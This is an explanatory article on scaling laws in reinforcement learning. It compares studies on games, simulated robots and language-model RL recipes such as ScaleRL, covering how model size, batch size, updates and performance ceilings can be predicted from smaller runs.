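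On this scale, the results from three video games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and a toy task with handwritten digits all roughly followed the formula

performance^(−β) = (a/N)^p + (b/E)^q

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps of experience, and the other letters are constants fitted to each task. As in pretraining, a larger model helps until it runs short of experience, and more experience helps until the model is too small to use it. The best model size therefore grows as a power of the computation. The exponent was between about 0.4 and 0.8, so with ten times the computation the best model is 2.5 to 6.3 times as large. Hilton and colleagues don't trust the exact exponents, partly because they could not afford to tune a separate learning-rate schedule for each budget.

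Developers can use intrinsic performance to choose a model size, but not to predict what score an agent will reach. It converts a score into the computation needed to reach it, and that amount is unknown for scores no agent has reached. Some tasks have a measure that avoids this problem. In the game CoinRun, the agent either collects a coin or fails, and on easy levels the ratio of failures to successes fell in proportion to computation^(−0.40). By that rule, an agent that fails 10% of the time would fail about 4% of the time with ten times the computation.

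### Ratings from head-to-head games

Elo ratings already provide a suitable measure for two-player games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Between random and perfect play, the best rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. An agent with twice its opponent's computation therefore wins roughly two games in three. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago.

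Researchers can also make Hex harder simply by enlarging the board. The computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each one-cell increase in board width, or about 118,000-fold from a 3×3 board to a 9×9 one. Curves that Jones fitted to results on small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as he added more board sizes to the fit. This is a rare case of small experiments predicting results on a harder task, though a larger Hex board keeps the same rules and goal.

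Elo ratings place all players on a single scale from weakest to strongest, so they can mislead in games such as StarCraft II, where one strategy can beat a second, the second can beat a third, and the third can beat the first.

### Predicting larger runs

Zheng and colleagues adapted Elo to single-player games. They set aside 1,024 versions of each game and tested every agent on all of them. On each version, they compared every pair of agents and gave the win to the one with the higher score, counting a tie as half a win. They then converted the win rates into ratings, setting the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero. Winning by 1 point counts as much as winning by 20, so the rating doesn't depend on how many points the designer attached to each achievement.

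They tested StarPilot and Craftax, a game in which the agent collects achievements by exploring, fighting and descending into a dungeon. The algorithm was A2C, which trains a policy and a value function together, as PPO does. At each of several budgets, they tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on four sizes of model, a total of 196 configurations. They fitted formulas to the results up to 10¹⁶ operations and used them to predict the best settings at 10¹⁷. After adding the larger runs to the fit, they had this formula for StarPilot:

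batch size = 0.000714 × computation^0.39

Under this rule, the batch should grow by a factor of about 2.5 with each tenfold increase in computation. The best learning rate hardly changed. The paper describes it as rising slightly with computation in Craftax, but it falls slightly in the final fitted formula, so the direction of the trend is uncertain.

Next, they used the predicted settings to train models of different sizes, ten times each, and fitted formulas for the best model size and the best rating. The table compares the predictions with the results.

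| Prediction | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Average return with predicted settings, at 10¹⁷ operations | 32.02 (best found: 32.3) | 63.46 (best found: 64.76) |
| Predicted model size, at 10¹⁸ | 31% too large | 3% too large |
| Predicted Elo, at 10¹⁸ | 1,152 (actual: 1,111) | 2,043 (actual: 2,088) |
| Predicted Elo, at 10¹⁹ | 1,393 (actual: 1,312) | 2,267 (actual: 2,186) |

Using the predicted batch sizes and learning rates reduced the return by at most 2%. The 31% error in model size hardly mattered, because that model's rating was only 8 points below the best. Average return was much harder to predict than Elo. In Craftax, a formula of the same kind didn't fit even the runs it was based on.

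At 10¹⁹ operations, searching over configurations would have taken too much computation, so the team trained only the one that the formulas recommended. The resulting agent scored 54.0% in Craftax, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result. It also used 135 billion frames, about 34 times the earlier agent's 4 billion. The record therefore shows how far a simple algorithm can go with more computation and suitable settings, but it is little evidence of how efficiently the algorithm learns.

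The formulas overestimated the rating at 10¹⁹ by about 80 points in both games, enough to turn an expected 50% win rate into 39%. In Craftax, the shortfall was larger over the last step alone. The rating should have risen by 224 points with each tenfold increase in computation, but it rose by only about 98 between the best result at 10¹⁸ and the run at 10¹⁹. The recommended configuration may not have been the best one at that scale, or progress may have been slowing, which a straight line can't capture.

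These runs were small compared with famous RL projects. Updating OpenAI Five's network alone took more than 6,000 times as much computation as the largest of these runs.

### When the smaller model did better

In Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with computation. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, fell behind it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and beat it again at 10¹⁵.

Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agent can enter the dungeon without fighting. On most levels of Craftax, the agent must defeat eight enemies before it can go down to the next level, but on the first level the way down is always open. Stone surrounds the entrance, so fighting is easier to learn than getting in, and the agent learns it first. Once the agent discovers the more rewarding dungeon, it heads straight there and stops fighting, although fighting would still earn points. Because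 it has replaced one skill with another, it doesn't need a larger network to hold both. A smaller model can train on more frames with the same computation, which gives it the advantage during this stage.

The agents' achievements fit this account. Up to 10¹⁴ operations, they improved mainly at fighting and rarely entered the dungeon, but at 3 × 10¹⁴ they entered it and avoided battles. Researchers use the term ray interference for conflicts like this, in which one source of reward suppresses learning from another. The explanation is still a conjecture because nobody has changed the door rule and repeated the experiment.

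The team left the 10¹⁴ results for Craftax out of its hyperparameter formulas because of this reversal. Someone with only the small runs could have drawn the wrong conclusion about model size.

### Different constants for each task

The best model size grew with computation at nearly the same rate in StarPilot and Craftax, with exponents of 0.44 and 0.43. But the constants multiplying these power laws differed tenfold, at 5.3 and 0.53, so at 10¹⁸ operations the best StarPilot model used about 14 times as much computation per frame as the best Craftax model. Part of this difference may come from the networks, because the StarPilot agent received images and the Craftax agent received a symbolic map. Still, applying the StarPilot formula to Craftax would have produced a model far too large.

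Hilton and colleagues found even larger differences. The exponents for Dota 2 and the easiest version of the digit task were very similar, but a model of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 to use its computation efficiently. They suspect that this is partly because rewards in Dota 2 arrive long after the actions that earned them. To test this, they made the algorithm for the digit task spread the credit for each reward over more of the preceding actions. The experience needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with the number of actions sharing the credit. This suggests that researchers might eventually be able to predict the constants from features of a task, but for now they have to measure them.

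Some settings also had no formula. Zheng and colleagues had to choose the entropy bonus separately for each game, using 0.01 in StarPilot and 0.001 in Craftax. They didn't need a formula for it because preliminary tests had shown that the best value didn't change with the budget.

### Algorithms that reuse old experience

Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can train many times on the same experience, which gives developers another choice to make. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, found that the experience needed to reach a given return follows

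steps needed = minimum + (constant / updates per step)^exponent

Suppose the minimum is 1 million steps, the exponent is 0.5, and an agent that makes one update per step needs another million. With four updates per step, it needs half a million extra, so the total falls from 2 million steps to 1.5 million, but the number of updates rises from 2 million to 6 million. The extra computation is worthwhile on a physical robot, where each step takes a long time, but it is wasteful in a fast simulator.

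The best batch size and learning rate both fell as the number of updates per step rose, again following power laws. Within each benchmark, Rybkin and colleagues could use one exponent for all the tasks, but each task needed its own constant.

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) added model size to these formulas. In their tests on simulated robots, large batches helped large networks but harmed small ones. A small network shares its weights between many situations, so fitting one batch of value estimates accurately can spoil its estimates elsewhere. The algorithm then uses those worse estimates as targets. To check this, they trained a second network to copy the first one's targets without influencing those targets. When a small network produced the targets, even a large copying network made poor predictions on new data.

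Their formula for the experience needed was off by 10% on average for the combinations of model size and update rate used to fit it, and by 18% for combinations outside that range. The formula for batch size had an average error of 49%, but this had little effect, because a batch up to twice the predicted size increased the experience needed by only about 16%. The best batch size varied up to about fortyfold between small and large networks, but using one fixed size required only about 3% more experience on average than using the size given by the formula, as long as the formulas still set the model size and the number of updates.

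Increasing only the number of updates would require 26% more experience on average than following the formulas, and enlarging only the model would require 11% more. The best balance between model size and number of updates differed between tasks. As a starting point, Fu and colleagues suggest enlarging the model and slightly raising the number of updates.

### A curve with a ceiling

For language models, Khatri and colleagues fitted the share of problems solved, R, to a curve that levels off:

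R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, and C is the computation used so far. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With an invented training recipe where R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours, the model solves 0.2 + 0.4/(1 + 0.25) = 0.52 of the problems after 8,000 GPU-hours. The table compares this recipe with a slower one that has a higher ceiling.

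| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.6, midpoint 2,000 | Ceiling 0.7, midpoint 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 8,000 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 32,000 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 128,000 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

A team that compared the two recipes at 8,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong one for a long run. A fitted curve can identify the better one early if it estimates the ceiling well.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. The team measured progress on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. In the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the results stayed close to its prediction up to 100,000. A power law of the kind used in pretraining, fitted to almost the same data, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the real curve was levelling off at about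 65%.

This test was easier than it sounds, because little improvement was left to predict. According to the fitted curve, the model had made about 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach about 98% by the end of the run. The team also predicted the rest of the run from the beginning of that same run, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from separate, far smaller runs. Still, the method worked in many shorter runs and on a much larger model, and an early estimate of the performance ceiling helps in deciding whether to continue a run.

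### What changed the ceiling and what changed the speed

The largest single improvement came from more precise arithmetic. In this kind of training, one program writes the answers and another updates the model, and their rounding differs slightly. If one program gives a token a probability of 0.100 and the other 0.103, the probability ratio in the training objective is 1.03 even though the policy hasn't changed. When Khatri and colleagues made both programs use 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

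The formula for the training objective also changed the ceiling. In PPO's objective, which GRPO and its variant DAPO share, a token stops contributing once its probability has moved past the clipping threshold. A newer objective, CISPO, limits the weight of such tokens but still lets the model learn from them. It reached a higher ceiling than DAPO and worked about equally well with limits of 4, 5 and 8. DAPO's ceiling depended on its clipping threshold, so a poor choice of threshold could limit the result however long the training ran.

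Other choices mainly affected speed. They included how the algorithm averages the loss over tokens and answers, how it normalizes advantages, and whether it drops problems that have become too easy. Running the two programs continuously, so that neither waited long for the other, also made training much faster.

The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. Most of the ceilings were now within 0.02 of each other, about what chance alone could produce. Even removing the precise arithmetic made little difference to this model, although it still hurt a larger one. A choice that raises the ceiling of one recipe may therefore do almost nothing in another.

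The following variations of ScaleRL show what more computation can buy.

| Variation | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches both looked worse at first, and a short comparison would have rejected them.

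The curve can't predict a breakdown. A recipe based on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more answers were cut off at the length limit. Khatri and colleagues recommend tracking the share of answers cut off, because runs with smaller batches typically became unstable once it reached 10–15%. Success on the held-out problems was also an imperfect guide to success elsewhere, since with small batches the model kept improving on those problems after it had stopped improving on other tests.

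### Dividing up the attempts

A developer with a fixed budget must also decide how often the model should attempt each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, split the total number of attempts into three factors:

total attempts = problems per batch × attempts per problem × updates

With about a million attempts and 32 problems per batch, a developer can make 4,096 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or 64 updates with 512 attempts per problem. Experiments comparing such divisions took about 120,000 GPU-hours and covered three language models.

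The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget, up to a limit. On problems that the main model initially solved 30–60% of the time, that limit was 512, and using up to 2,048 attempts brought no further benefit. On problems it solved at most one time in 16, the limit was lower, because many of the extra attempts went to problems that the model still couldn't solve. On the easier set, varying the number of problems per batch changed the success rate by only 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for varying the number of attempts per problem.

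On the easier set, extra attempts per problem mostly made the model more consistent, so that it more often got all four of its answers to a problem right, while on the harder set they helped it find at least one right answer. Cheng and colleagues also found that training on some problems could interfere with others, leaving some initially solvable problems with a success rate near zero. More attempts per problem spread the improvement more evenly.

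The general trend held for all three models, but the best number of attempts depended on the model, the difficulty of the problems and how many there were. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best number stopped rising at 256, and a model trained with 512 attempts overfitted. Easier and harder problems also needed different versions of the algorithm, because an entropy bonus and a penalty for diverging from the original model helped on the easier ones but made training on the harder ones unstable. A developer therefore has to measure how difficult the problems are for a particular model before using the formulas.

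### How far the predictions reach

These studies show that RL can be predictable when the training recipe is stable and the set of tasks is fixed. Small runs can then narrow down good settings for larger ones, and sometimes forecast their results. None of the studies shows that a formula fitted to one kind of task gives the right settings for another without new measurements. Jones came closest, but the tasks in that study differed only in board size.

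A scaling law replaces a fixed setting with a formula whose constants have to suit the task. Researchers could fit the constants on several games, use them unchanged on others, and measure how much performance is lost by sharing them. Adkins and colleagues measured this kind of loss for shared settings. The differences between StarPilot and Craftax suggest that the loss would be large for model size. It might be small for batch size, where a wide range of values often works.

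Until such constants transfer, each new task needs its own measurements, which can take more computation than the run they are meant to guide. Zheng and colleagues tested 196 configurations at 10¹⁷ operations per run, with five runs each, which took about ten times as much computation as one run at 10¹⁹. Much of that computation went into checking the predictions, a step a developer could skip. But if the smaller grids also had five runs per configuration, the grids up to 10¹⁶ alone took about 1.4 times as much computation as the 10¹⁹ run.

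Fitting a scaling law therefore makes most sense when the final run is very large or when many runs can share the same constants. This applies to companies that train one language model on thousands of tasks, as long as the constants still hold when the model and the mix of tasks change. A robotics team with a new machine and a modest budget would often do better to use the computation for an ordinary hyperparameter search.
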